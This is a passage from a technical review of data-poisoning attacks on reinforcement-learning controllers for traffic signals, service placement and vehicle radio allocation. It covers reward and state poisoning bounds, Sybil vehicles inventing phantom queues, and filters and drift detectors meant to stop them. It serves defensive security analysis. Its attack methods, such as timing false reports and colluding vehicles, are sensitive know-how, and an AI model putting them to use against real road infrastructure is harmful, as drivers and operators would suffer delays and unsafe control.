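- **Δ₂** is (1 − γ)/2 times the largest gap between the best action and the attacker's preferred one. If Δ is below it, the attacker can't impose the whole target policy, though the agent may still make other mistakes.
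- **Δ₃** is (1 + γ)/2 times the largest gap the attacker has to overturn. If Δ is above it, an attack exists that imposes the target policy at all but a finite number of steps.

In the placement example, moving now costs 174, and staying for one more step before moving costs 24 + 0.9 × 174 = 180.6. The gap is 6.6, so Δ₁ is 0.33 ms and Δ₃ is 6.27 ms. An attacker who could set every error freely would need just over 3.3 ms. The safe threshold, Δ₁, is ten times too cautious here because the proof assumes that the errors in both values can be as bad as possible at once. In this example, both plans soon put the service on the same server, where they share the same errors. A defender who relies on Δ₁ can tolerate very few false reports. If 2% of the vehicles report 6 ms instead of 24, the error already exceeds it.

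Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards with larger gaps between good and bad actions. Multiplying the reward by ten doesn't help when vehicles report the delay, because it multiplies the false reports by ten too.

How quickly an attack works depends on what the attacker can see. A non-adaptive attacker chooses the error in each reward using only the state, the action and the next state. It has to wait for random exploration to bring the agent to the states that matter, and the wait can grow exponentially with the number of states. An adaptive attacker also reads the agent's value table as it changes, and uses false rewards to lead the agent from one target state to the next. The time then grows only polynomially if there are few target states and the errors can be large.

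Zhang and colleagues illustrated this on a chain of five states, where an ordinary move earns −0.1 and reaching the goal earns 1. With errors of up to 0.2, their non-adaptive attack left the agent off the target policy for 9,430 of 100,000 steps. With errors of up to 1, their adaptive attack needed only about 30 steps. With errors of up to 0.1, adaptive attacks did no better than non-adaptive ones but still worked. Δ₃ in this task is 0.132, so a limit below Δ₃ does not show that an agent is safe.

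### Why well-timed false rewards do more damage

A neural network that handles continuous traffic states is very different from a table of values. In *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022) attacked deep agents. Their attacker knows neither the learning algorithm nor how the environment responds to actions, but sees each state, action and reward, and penalises the agent for certain actions.

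Their attacks need few false rewards because, as in the placement example, the attacker rarely has to intervene once the agent has learned to avoid the penalised actions. In eight simulated tasks, including balancing a pole and controlling a running robot, the team limited the attacker to between 0.5% and 20% of the training steps. They tested six algorithms, including PPO, which some signal controllers use. In most cases the attack greatly reduced the performance of the agent's best policy. It failed in a few, such as a lunar-landing task with one variant of deep Q-learning.

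False rewards at random times did much less harm, and the agent usually performed about as well as it did without an attack. On average they shift the reward for every action by the same amount, which doesn't change the agent's decisions unless some policies end the task sooner than others. The share of false records in a log is a poor measure of harm because false rewards in 1% of records, all for one action, can do more harm than false rewards in 10% of records spread evenly across actions.

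In these experiments, Xu and colleagues made each reward error larger than the difference in average reward per step between the best and worst policies, because smaller errors might have had no effect. A range check in a deployed vehicular network could reject many rewards with errors this large.

The 2022 attacks could ruin a policy but couldn't impose one the attacker chose. In *Universal Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Singh later used false rewards to steer deep agents to various target policies. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in RL* (2025) describes false rewards that plant a backdoor, meaning behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.

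### Why some environments are harder to poison

*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) examines which environments an attacker can't poison with only small changes to the rewards. It studies linear Markov decision processes, in which the reward and the transition probabilities are linear functions of features that describe each state and action. The changes count as small if their total grows more slowly than the number of training episodes, so that the average change per episode shrinks towards zero.

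An attack that needs little interference must let the attacker stop interfering once the agent follows the target policy. The test searches for altered rewards that, in every state the target policy visits, leave the reward for the target action unchanged and make that action better than every alternative by at least ε. Finding the largest possible ε is a convex quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software can solve. An attack that needs little interference exists if and only if the largest ε is greater than zero.

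Some environments resist false rewards because when two actions have nearly the same features, an attacker can't make one look much worse without also changing the other. In a table, each combination of state and action has its own entry, so this protection disappears and the attack's success depends on how large each error is allowed to be. In that case, the team's formula reduces to Zhang and colleagues' Δ₃.

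In the placement example, an attacker who falsely reports 28 ms after each move can stop once the agent has given up moving the service. Falsely reporting 6 ms from the bad server takes more effort because the attacker has to continue, or the agent would go back to moving the service.

The team tested the prediction on three simulated control tasks, after training a network to find linear features for each. They collected 100 learned versions of each task that the test classified as vulnerable and 100 that it classified as robust. Attacks succeeded in 97–100% of the vulnerable versions and failed in 88–95% of the robust ones, depending on the task and the measure of success. A city couldn't use the test to certify a junction, because these figures describe the learned features, and Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no guarantee for the original, non-linear environment.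 Training is also partly random, so the same task came out as vulnerable in some runs and robust in others.

### Where the assumptions fail on a road

Roads violate several of these assumptions, sometimes to the attacker's disadvantage and sometimes to the defender's.

The attackers in these papers have more access than most real attackers would have. Zhang and colleagues' attacker can read the agent's values and change any reward directly. Someone who has compromised a few on-board units supplies only some of the reports that are averaged to compute the reward, and can't see the agent's values. The fastest adaptive attacks therefore look unrealistic unless the attacker has also broken into the operator's server.

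The theory also assumes that the environment doesn't change, but traffic varies with the hour, the season and roadworks. Zhang and colleagues' proof requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, and some states are rare. A stadium might empty only 20 times a year, so the agent's estimates for that situation could take longer than the controller's working life to converge. In such rare states, a handful of false rewards may be most of the evidence the agent has.

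Neural networks weaken the guarantee further. The proof that values stay within Δ/(1 − γ) applies to a table, where each update changes one entry. When a network updates its value for one traffic state, it also changes its values for others, and the error there might be larger. A DRL controller is therefore not provably safe even if the false rewards stay below Δ₁.

The measure of the attacker's effort is perhaps the most misleading assumption for a defender. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues add up the changes to the rewards, not the devices and time an attacker needs. Once five vans have compromised units, the thousandth false report takes no more effort than the first. In an environment classed as robust under the theory, the attacker may only have to keep sending reports, which vans that pass the same junction every working day can do.

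An assessor can still calculate a useful first estimate from the controller's discount factor, the rewards for its main options, and the largest error in the average reward that the attacker in the threat model could cause. If that error is large enough, or nearly large enough, to change an important decision, the next step is to train a copy of the controller in a simulator with the same false rewards.

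### Recent evidence from traffic and radio control

Little research exists on reward poisoning of traffic controllers. In October 2026, Saleh and colleagues compared seven earlier attacks on learning-based and connected-vehicle signal control, and only the one in *Promoting or Hindering* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) targets the reward. Saleh and colleagues class it as not realisable because it changes the reward itself rather than a message that an attacker could inject. The objection is fair for most signal controllers, but not for service placement designs in which vehicles report the delay. Saleh and colleagues' own attack sends false vehicle counts to a controller with frozen weights, so it provides no evidence about poisoning.

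Two newer studies cover radio control, though neither involves vehicles. Tashman and Cherkaoui (2026), in *When Critics Disagree*, attacked an agent that serves users who share spectrum with others. The agent sets transmission power and adjusts a reflecting surface, which is a panel that redirects radio signals. The attack times its false rewards according to the disagreement between the agent's critics. It consistently did more damage than false rewards given at regular intervals or triggered by exploration, and it removed much of the benefit of the reflecting surface. *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026) considers an attacker who reverses or shrinks the reward whenever the agent has been performing well. It assumes that the attacker knows both the environment and the learning algorithm, which is a hard condition to meet for anyone outside the network operator.

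Tashman and Cherkaoui's comparison fits Xu and colleagues' finding that timing matters. Adding random noise to the rewards is an easy robustness test, but a controller that passes it may still fail against an attacker who chooses when to send false reports.

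## Estimating the harm from false state reports

An attacker who can't change an agent's reward may still be able to change the state it observes. For example, false reports to the signal controller that Saleh and colleagues attacked alter the queue lengths it acts on, but can't alter its reward. If an agent like this is still learning, one false queue length affects it in three places.

### One false queue length, three effects

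Suppose a controller has just given the main street a green light. Fourteen cars are now waiting on the main street and eight on the side street, but phantom cars raise the reported side-street queue to 20. The reward comes from roadside sensors and is accurate.

The false number first affects which action the agent chooses. The agent gives the side street the next green light, and 14 drivers wait while a shorter queue clears. If the controller's weights are frozen, the false number has no other effect.

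The false number is also recorded as the next state for the previous decision. In the earlier example, the agent's estimate for giving the main street a green light was −20. It received a reward of −4 and reached a state worth −15, so the target was −17.5. If the phantoms lower that state's apparent value to −24, the target becomes −4 + 0.9 × (−24) = −25.6. With α = 0.1, the estimate for the green light then falls to −20.56 instead of rising to −19.75.

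If V(s) is the agent's estimate for the best action in state s, replacing the true next state s′ with a false one ŝ′ changes the target by γ[V(ŝ′) − V(s′)]. Here the change is −8.1, which has the same effect as lowering the reward from −4 to −12.1. A range check on rewards can't catch this error, because the reward is genuine. A false next state can also cause a larger error than a false reward that passes the range check. If rewards always lie between −10 and 0, such a reward changes the target by at most 10. Values can lie between −100 and 0 when γ = 0.9, so a false next state could in principle change the target by up to 90, though few real states are that extreme.

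Finally, after its next decision, the agent updates the value of the reported state, with 20 cars, and learns nothing about the true state, with eight. Suppose the side street's green light lasts long enough for the eight real cars to leave. If the 12 phantoms stop transmitting at the same time, the record shows one green light clearing 20 cars, and the agent will underestimate how long a real queue of 20 takes to clear. If they keep transmitting, the record shows 12 cars that didn't move, and the agent may learn that a green light for the side street achieves little.

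One false queue length appears in two consecutive records in the replay memory, first as the next state and then as the current state. If an operator deletes only the second record, the false value is still used to compute the training target for the first.

### The same error in a labelled dataset

A corrupted feature in a supervised dataset has only one of these effects. Suppose an engineer trains a model to predict how long a queue takes to clear, and an attacker changes the queue length in one row from 8 to 20 but leaves the measured time at 16 seconds. That row teaches the model that 20 cars clear in 16 seconds, much as the agent learned. But no other row's label is calculated from the false number, and the model doesn't choose which queues the engineer measures next.

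In *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics*, Sun, Huo and Huang (2020) conclude that, with the same effort, an attacker can do more damage to a reinforcement learner than to a supervised one, but will find it harder to achieve a specific result. An action that looks bad now may lead to a better state later, so an attacker who considers only the immediate reward could end up helping the agent.

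### Choosing which updates to corrupt

The same 2020 paper introduced VA2C-P, a training-time attack on agents that update their policy after each batch of new experience, as PPO agents do. The attacker intercepts each batch before the update and can change its states, actions or rewards. A budget limits how many updates the attacker can corrupt and how much it can change each batch.

The attack concentrates on the updates that are easiest to influence, which are those with a small stability radius. Sun and colleagues define this radius as the smallest change to the batch that shifts the resulting policy by more than a chosen amount δ. The attacker estimates how far the available corruption would shift the policy, and corrupts the batch only when the shift is large compared with those in earlier updates. It also trains its own critic on the genuine data to judge which changes would make the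 policy worse.

Sun and colleagues proved that a change smaller than the stability radius can reduce the agent's return by at most 4δ²γA/(1 − γ)² + 2δA/(1 − γ), where A is the largest gap between the value of any action and the policy's average value in the same state. If δ = 0.01, the bound is about 0.24A with γ = 0.9 but about 6A with γ = 0.99, so it offers little reassurance for a controller that plans far ahead.

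The VA2C-P attack was tested on four policy-gradient algorithms, including PPO, in five simulated tasks such as balancing a pole and making a robot hop. Averaged over ten runs, it almost always reduced the agent's reward more than a version that made the same kind of changes at random times. Random changes to the rewards did even less harm and sometimes improved the agent's performance.

Another attack, which had worked against deep Q-learning, treats the agent's actions much like a classifier's labels and changes each state just enough to make the target action the most probable. It mostly failed here because policy-gradient agents choose actions at random according to their probabilities, so an agent that gives the target action a 51% probability still chooses other actions 49% of the time.

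VA2C-P requires much more access than an attacker with a few vehicles has. It alters a batch after seeing all of it, whereas such an attacker would have to send each report without knowing the rest of the batch. The agent has already acted on genuine states by the time VA2C-P alters them, so these experiments don't measure how a false report affects the agent's choice of action. Sun and colleagues also attacked an agent with a replay memory, but they altered only rewards in that test, so it provides no evidence about stored false states.

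### Forcing one action in one situation

A training-time attack can also target a single decision. In the workshop paper *Execute Order 66*, Foley, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) trained PPO agents to play two Atari games. They slightly altered some of the training images so that the agent would take a chosen action in one chosen situation, but left the actions and rewards in the training data unchanged.

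Each training step moves the network's weights in a direction, called the gradient, that should improve its play. Moving them in a different direction would make the attacker's chosen action more likely in the chosen situation. The attack alters the images so that the two directions align as closely as possible. Training the agent to play the game then also makes it more likely to take the attacker's action.

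In Seaquest, a game with 18 actions, clean agents scored 1,696 on average. In the chosen situation, they assigned a 72% probability to moving up and right while firing. Foley and colleagues altered 25% of the training data and trained ten agents for each forced action. They changed each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, by at most 1 in one test and at most 8 in another.

| Forced action | Probability, changes of up to 1 | Probability, changes of up to 8 | Average score, changes of up to 8 |
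|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 77% | 93% | 948 |
| Down | 30% | 66% | 858 |
| Up and right | 76% | 88% | 2,139 |
| Down and left | 79% | 85% | 842 |

For three of the four actions, the score fell by 44–50%, which an operator who monitors performance would notice. The exception was an action very similar to the one that clean agents preferred. In Breakout, a simpler game, changes of at most 1 could force any of the four actions without reducing the agent's overall performance. But clean agents chose fairly evenly between the actions in that situation, so the choice probably didn't matter much. Foley and colleagues also tied the forced action to a watermark on the screen, which makes the attack a backdoor.

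The attack needs access to the agent's weights. It failed when the team prepared the altered images using a different agent, even though they altered all the training data. Because PPO discards old experience, the attacker also has to prepare new images throughout training. The attack is therefore more relevant to an insider, or an intruder in the operator's training system, than to someone with a compromised car. An image also contains thousands of values that an attacker can change slightly, while Saleh and colleagues' controller receives 16 numbers, of which their attacker changes two.

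### Corrupted logs

Later studies have corrupted stored logs, which is closer to what happens when an operator retrains a controller on a month of its own data. *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption* (2023) describes tests that add random noise of one standard deviation to 30% of the records, corrupting states, actions, rewards and next states separately. Two leading algorithms of the time were especially vulnerable to corrupted states and next states. In *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2023), corrupted next states reduced performance more than corrupted rewards did, even at a lower level of corruption. This is consistent with the calculation above, in which a false next state could change a target more than a false reward could.

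The 2023 tests also included behaviour cloning, a supervised method that copies the logged actions and doesn't use rewards or next states. Its performance fell by only 0.4% on average, but this probably overstates its robustness, because two of the four kinds of corruption can't affect it. Behaviour cloning also copies the controller that produced the log, whereas the main reason for using reinforcement learning is to find a better one.

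More recent work still treats false states and false next states as separate problems. *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (2025) adds noise to states to imitate sensor failure, and separately shuffles next states to break the link between an action and its consequences. A false vehicle report corrupts both, because the same value appears as the next state in one record and the state in the following one.

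### Run-time attacks on traffic signals

The most detailed evidence on traffic signals comes from run-time attacks. Saleh and colleagues attacked a PPO controller at a simulated intersection in Cologne. The controller chooses one of eight phases every ten seconds, based on the queue length and the first car's waiting time in each of eight lanes. The attacker can only add vehicles to the two lanes of one approach. In the main test, the attacker sees only its own approach and the current phase, and trains a surrogate model on those observations to predict the controller's actions.

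| Attacker | Average wait with up to 10 invented vehicles per lane | With up to 20 per lane |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 s | 5.3 s |
| Adds a random number, with no knowledge of the controller | 9.8 s | 16.2 s |
| Uses a surrogate and sees its own approach | 15.4 s | 27.2 s |
| Uses a surrogate and sees every approach | 16.7 s | 26.7 s |
| Always adds the maximum, with no knowledge of the controller | 17.5 s | 28.4 s |

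An attacker with no knowledge of the controller did as much harm as an informed one, because inventing more vehicles always pushes the controller in the same direction. Keeping the controller's weights secret would therefore provide little protection. With ten invented vehicles per lane, the share of green time for the attacker's approach rose from 46% to 66%. The average wait on that approach fell from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds, while on the other approaches it rose from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds. With 20 invented vehicles per lane, the attacker's approach got 72% of the green time.

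Allowing the attacker to make impossible changes would exaggerate the danger. In a separate comparison at the lower budget, an attacker who knew the weights but could only add vehicles raised the average wait to 17.0 seconds, while one who could change any value in either direction raised it to 56.4 seconds.

An attacker who invents ten vehicles in each of two lanes needs 20 identities, and a single device could hold 20 certificates under the American design. The larger budget would require two devices. Saleh and colleagues don't claim that one authenticated vehicle can appear as that many, so whether the attack is feasible depends on how the city counts vehicles. Twenty invented vehicles would also fill the 150-metre lane in the earlier example before any real car arrived.

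The headline figures come from one of the more vulnerable controllers. Across five controllers trained the same way with different random seeds, the lower budget raised the average wait from 5.4 to 11.9 seconds. All the results come from one intersection, where even the 27.2-second wait under attack was shorter than the 38.9 seconds under a fixed-time plan without an attack.

*Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles* (Qu, Tang and Ma, 2021) simulated a larger network, with 493 vehicles and 30 signalised intersections in Monaco. The attack again took place at run time, after the signal controllers had finished training. Thirty of the vehicles colluded, and each could report itself as up to ten vehicles. The colluders used reinforcement learning to decide how many to report. Their average wait fell from 15.3 to 1.2 seconds, while the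 other vehicles' average wait rose from 25.3 to 40.9 seconds.

A simple attack again worked nearly as well as the learned one. When the colluders always reported as ten vehicles each, their average wait was 2.0 seconds and everyone else's was 37.6. This made the 30 colluding cars look like 300, or 39% of the apparent traffic. The learned attack also raised the average wait across all vehicles from about 25 to 39 seconds, so an operator could have noticed this selfish attack from the average alone. The increase for other drivers varied a lot between the five groups of colluders tested.

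### Run-time attacks on radio allocation

*Efficient Adversarial Attacks Against DRL-Based Resource Allocation in Intelligent O-RAN for V2X* (Ergu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) falsifies signal measurements instead of vehicle counts. The target is a pre-trained PPO agent that divides radio capacity among vehicles in an open radio access network, which lets operators combine equipment and software from different suppliers. False measurements of signal strength or channel quality lead the agent to give capacity to the wrong vehicles.

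The strongest attack in the study reduced the packet delivery rate from 82.58% to 22.26%. This rate is defined as the share of attempts to allocate radio capacity that succeed, so it doesn't directly count the packets that vehicles receive. The abstract describes a 77.74% reduction, but that appears to be the share of attempts that failed under attack. The actual reduction is 60 percentage points, or 73% of the original rate. Data rates fell by 29–40%, and delay for the most time-critical services rose by up to 150%.

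These figures are closer to a worst case than Saleh and colleagues' results. The attacks are mostly white-box, and two of the three methods alter every user's measurements in turn, while a compromised car normally reports only its own. Measurements are also continuous, so an attacker can make smaller changes than a count of vehicles would allow. Ergu and colleagues' strongest attack needed changes of only 0.01 on the scale the agent uses for its inputs.

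### When the agent goes on learning

In these run-time studies, the controller does not learn from the false reports. The studies measure how the reports affect its choice of action, so they are a reasonable guide to the early effects of an attack on an agent that is still learning. Over a longer period, learning could reduce or increase the harm.

For example, suppose a controller should always give the green light to the street with more real cars, and has learned from honest data that a reported queue of 20 on a side street means 20 cars. An attacker then adds 12 phantoms to eight real cars in a share p of the cases in which the controller sees a queue of 20. If the reward is accurate, the controller learns that a reported queue of 20 contains 20 − 12p real cars on average. Once p exceeds one half, this average is below 14, so the controller no longer gives a reported queue of 20 priority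 over 14 cars on the main street.

The attack no longer works, but the controller now discounts accurate reports too. When 20 real cars are waiting on the side street, it gives the green light to 14 cars on the main street. The harm has moved to the side street, and it continues after the attack ends. The controller corrects its estimate only by giving real queues of 20 a green light, which it does when the main street is quieter or when it explores.

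If the controller calculates its reward from the same reports, this correction may never happen. Suppose it earns a reward for reducing the reported queue, and the phantoms disappear after each green light. It then earns credit for clearing 20 cars when only eight were there, and learns to favour the phantoms even more. Measuring the reward with separate sensors therefore gives a learning controller some protection, though it can still learn to distrust honest reports.

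Qu and colleagues suggested updating signal policies often, because their colluders needed many rounds of practice to learn an effective attack. They estimated that 1,000 rounds would take at least a year on real roads. This advice seems risky because colluders need no practice to always report as ten vehicles, and every update that uses reports from the road is another opportunity for poisoning. Frequent updates make more sense if the operator trains the new policy on data that vehicles can't falsify.

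False reports that fail as a run-time attack may still do harm if the operator later retrains the controller on them. In Saleh and colleagues' comparison, one method altered only about 4% of the controller's inputs and left the average wait at 5.2 seconds, but a log of that period would still contain the false reports.

### The missing experiments

None of the studies above sends realistic false vehicle reports to a signal controller while it learns and then measures whether the controller recovers. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025) has the closest general design. Its agent first trains on a corrupted log, then keeps learning from new experience in which some states or next states are also false. In one version, the attacker picks the next state with the lowest value by the agent's own estimate, within a set distance of the true one. However,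 the size of each change depends on the spread of the data, so it doesn't reflect how many cars an attacker could invent.

A useful traffic experiment would vary four things:

- **Where the false number enters.** One agent would act on the false queue length but learn from the true one. Others would receive it only as the state they update or only as the next state, and a final agent would receive it in all three places.
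- **The source of the reward.** Half the agents would use the same vehicle reports for the reward, and half would use separate sensors.
- **How long the agent keeps its data.** The same attack could last longer in deep Q-learning, with its replay memory, than in PPO.
- **The kind of error.** Random sensor faults of the same average size would show how much of the harm comes from the attacker's choices.

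The experimenters should measure the delay on each approach during the attack and after it stops, because the harm may move from one street to another. They should train a supervised model on the same reports, for example to predict how long queues take to clear, since none of these studies compares supervised and reinforcement learning under the same false vehicle reports. Each condition would need several training runs, because even with frozen weights and the same attack, the average wait for Saleh and colleagues' five retrained controllers ranged from 10.0 to 13.3 seconds.

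## Filtering suspicious reports when normal traffic keeps changing

An operator who can't stop false reports from arriving can try to remove them before the agent learns from them. Supervised learning has several methods for this, known as data cleaning or sanitisation. Most of them compare each record with normal data, but in a vehicular network normal data at 8 a.m. looks very different from normal data at midnight.

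### Four cleaning methods and what they assume

The simplest method is outlier removal. For the junction camera with 500 mislabelled pictures out of 10,000, a filter would calculate the centre of each class, such as the average measurements of everything labelled "lorry", and discard the pictures furthest from their class's centre. This assumes a fixed dataset, where the centres don't move, but normal traffic changes through the day. A queue of 20 cars is an outlier at 3 a.m. and ordinary at 8 a.m. Outlier removal can also delete records that the agent needs. If an agent deliberately tries an apparently inferior phase in 1% of its decisions, a filter that discards the rarest 1% of records could remove most of what the agent learned by exploring.

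A nearest-neighbour check compares each label with the labels of the most similar examples. If nine of the ten pictures most like a given picture are labelled "bus" and that picture is labelled "lorry", its label is probably wrong. The check relies on samples being independent, so that an error in one doesn't make errors in its neighbours more likely. On a road, the record most similar to the current one often comes from a few seconds earlier, and during an attack that record is probably false too. A Sybil attacker can also supply most of the neighbours. The check works better if it compares only records from different days and different devices, though pseudonyms make it hard to tell devices apart.

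An operator can also compare new data with a trusted clean set, such as 1,000 pictures that two people have checked. This assumes stable classes, which is reasonable for buses and lorries but not for delays. Comparing reports with a clean set from January may flag honest ones in August, when roadworks have closed a lane. The method can still work if the operator keeps renewing the clean set from equipment that vehicles can't write to.

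The fourth method trains a classifier on known attacks, so it needs labelled attacks that resemble future ones. Operators have few real attacks to label, and *Knowledge Transfer for Collaborative Misbehavior Detection in Untrusted Vehicular Environments* (2024) warns that malicious insiders may change their behaviour over time. Sequential learning doesn't directly cause either problem.

Some methods repair labels instead of deleting records. In *LFD-IDS*, Pooranian, Taheri and Martinelli (2025) protect an intrusion detector that learns from connected vehicles' sensor data, such as tyre pressure, temperature and location. Their defence treats the labels on a small part of the training set as correct and predicts new labels for the rest by clustering similar records. They report at least 90% accuracy in identifying attacks. Rewards are harder to repair, because two similar decisions can lead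 to very different delays even when nobody has tampered with the data.

Filters can fail on a fixed dataset too if the attacker plans for them. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) describes three attacks that get past a broad range of filters, including some based on nearest neighbours and on distance to class centres. None of the existing attacks the study tested could do this. A filter's success against an attacker who ignores it is therefore weak evidence that it is secure.

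### Filters for data that arrives one record at a time

Online learning is closer to what a traffic controller does, because the model updates after each new example. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) began the systematic study of poisoning in this setting. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) analysed four filters that protect a simple two-class classifier. The attacker in this analysis knows the filter and adds only examples that pass it.

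The weakest filter, such as a range check on reported delays, rejects examples whose overall size exceeds a limit. Against this filter, an attacker can provably bring the classifier within a distance ε of a target using a number of examples that grows only with log(1/ε). Halving the remaining distance therefore takes at most a fixed number of extra examples.

Another filter accepts examples from the attacker but has a human or an automated annotator label them. With some data, this can make the attacker's target impossible to reach. Annotators cannot label an agent's rewards this way, but an operator can get much the same protection by measuring the delay with its own equipment.

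The other two filters learn from a clean starting set. One rejects examples far from the centre of their class. The other, the slab defence, measures that distance only along the line joining the two class centres, the direction that matters most for telling the classes apart. Wang and colleagues concluded that the slab defence may be highly effective. Filters in general worked well when the two classes were far apart, and worse when the data had many dimensions and the classes were close together. A delay is a number with no classes, so the slab defence has no direct equivalent for an agent's rewards. An operator can only measure how far a delay is from the expected value, which has to be updated as traffic changes.

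### Why drift and poisoning can look identical

Drift is legitimate change in the data over time. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection for Identifying Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024) gives the usual definition: for a supervised learner with inputs X and labels Y, drift occurs when P_t(X, Y) ≠ P_(t+1)(X, Y). In virtual drift, only the input distribution P(X) changes. For example, long queues become more common in the morning, but a queue of 20 takes as long to clear as before. In real drift, the relationship P(Y | X) changes. For example, roadworks might close a lane, so that a queue of 20 takes twice as long to clear.

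Real drift can be harder to see. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) points out that real drift can make a detector's decisions wrong while the distribution of the observed data stays the same. An operator who monitors only queue lengths could miss it.

Poisoning can change the distribution of reports in the same way as a normal change in traffic. Suppose all the vehicles using a service report 24 ms, and then half of them start to report 6 ms. A new base station may have given those vehicles a faster connection, or an attacker may have taken over half the identities. Both causes can produce identical reports, in which case no statistical test on the reports alone can tell them apart.

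The duration of a change doesn't distinguish poisoning from normal drift either. *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (2025) shows that normal drift in radio signal strength can be abrupt or gradual, persistent or transient, and one-off or recurring. The study's detector triggers retraining when it finds drift, so an attacker who could imitate drift would have some control over when such a model retrains and what it learns.

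Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, use the term "adversarial concept drift" for poisoning that interferes with how a model adapts to changing data. The drift detectors they reviewed typically track a model's error rate or compare recent data with older data, and treat any change as genuine. An attacker can therefore inject a false change while conditions are stable, so that the model adapts to it. The attacker can also send contrary data during a real change, so that the model adapts slowly or not at all. During roadworks, for example, this might mean reporting the short delays that were normal the week before.

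They also distinguish isolated false records, which an outlier filter may catch at low rates, from a coherent set that looks like a new pattern of normal data. The coherent set passes the filter because its records are consistent with each other. A Sybil attacker is well placed to create such a set.

Korycki and Krawczyk's own detector is a neural network that learns to reconstruct recent data and signals drift when the trend in its reconstruction error changes. They report that it is robust to poisoning, but it works on data streams with at least some labels. They also expect the attacker to supply only a small part of the data, whereas in the earlier example 24 compromised devices out of 500 could supply half the apparent traffic.

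Later work has found more weaknesses in drift detectors. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer's *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (2024) showed that common detectors can miss drift that follows certain patterns. Yang, Lie and Papernot's *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) found that attacks on malware classifiers work differently against the drift detectors used with those classifiers. A city that adds a drift detector to its controller therefore needs to test the detector as well.

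### Information that separates them

A filter that only detects a change in traffic reports lacks information about its cause. Barboza (2026) argues in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* that the usual definition of concept drift doesn't identify which part of the data-generating process has changed. In Barboza's simulated data streams, changes with different causes left distinct patterns in the data and in a model's predictions.

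A similar approach can help with delay reports. The delay has several sources, including the radio link and the wait at the edge server, and the operator can measure some of these itself. If reported delays fall from 24 to 15 ms while the server's own log and the base station's signal measurements show no improvement, false reports become much more likely. The operator can also check whether roadworks, new equipment or a software update explains the change, or test the service with its own vehicle in the area. If that vehicle waits 24 ms where most others report 6 ms, the difference is good evidence of a problem.

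Knowing how many devices report a change also helps. A new base station affects every vehicle that connects to it, whereas an attack changes only the reports from devices the attacker controls. Pseudonyms hide how many devices sent the reports, so the operator may need the credential authority's help to count them.

Without such information, a filter treats honest vehicles and attackers alike. *Privacy Preserving Machine Learning Workflow* (2026) explicitly uses a single test in a federated setting to flag any participant whose data differs from the others', whether honest or malicious. One of its examples is a set of medical images that differs because it comes from a different machine. In a city, the equivalent might be a district with older base stations, which the agent would never learn to serve if the operator excluded it.

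### From clean histories to a moving prediction

Many detectors for vehicular data analyse sequences instead of single values, because the preceding values can make an otherwise ordinary delay suspicious. One common design is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. A network trained only on normal sequences reconstructs unusual ones poorly, so a large reconstruction error raises an alarm.

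This design needs clean training data. *π-ROAD* (2020), which looks for changes in highway traffic conditions, trains its autoencoders on historical periods labelled as free of events. *A Robust Multi-Stage Intrusion Detection System for In-Vehicle Network Security* (2024) trains an autoencoder on normal messages from a car's internal network. These messages probably change less than city traffic does, so a clean history of them is likely to stay useful for longer.

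Talpur and Gurusamy (2022), in *GFCL*, replaced the fixed history with one that moves. They designed their filter for the false delay reports from their own 2021 attack, and it needs no labelled attacks. They argue that standard machine-learning defences are ineffective for DRL because the agent learns from continuous interaction with an environment that changes. The filter comes before the agent, so that only vehicles it classes as legitimate contribute to the reward. It works in five steps:

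1. Each edge server collects a window of 200 delay values and standardises them by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation.
2. A recurrent neural network learns from these values and predicts the next 20.
3. Five local servers send their trained weights to a sixth, which averages them with equal weight. This step has its own weakness, because a malicious server can send false weights.
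4. The sixth server compares each reported delay with the prediction, and treats the vehicle as under attack if they differ by more than 10.
5. The window moves forward by one time slot, and the servers train again.

The recurrent network consists of gated recurrent units, or GRUs. A GRU reads a sequence one value at a time and keeps a memory, h. At each step it calculates a candidate memory h′ from the new value and the old memory, and then combines the two:

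h_t = z_t h_(t−1) + (1 − z_t) h′_t

The network learns to set z_t, which lies between 0 and 1. A value near 1 keeps the old memory, and a value near 0 replaces it.

One advantage of this design for vehicular networks is that the filter doesn't need a history for each vehicle, because it assumes that vehicles close together on the same route have similar delays. A vehicle that has just changed its pseudonym is therefore no harder to check than any other.

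The threshold is less well justified. Talpur and Gurusamy chose 10 because the largest training error was 7, but that is a mean squared error, which isn't directly comparable with a difference between two delays. If they calculated it from delays in milliseconds, the typical error was about 2.6 ms, so a limit of 10 ms is generous.

### Results in three cities

Talpur and Gurusamy tested the filter on recorded taxi journeys in San Francisco, Rome and Beijing. They trained it for ten rounds and varied the share of vehicles under attack from 10% to 50%. The detection rate is the share of false reports that the filter rejects, and the false positive rate is the share of honest reports that it rejects. Averaging their ten rounds gives these figures:

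| City | Detection, 10% attacked | False positives, 10% attacked | Detection, 50% attacked | False positives, 50% attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| Rome | 0.70 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Beijing | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.69 | 0.10 |

Rome's result is the best, because the filter never rejected an honest report. Even there, about 30% of the false reports passed.

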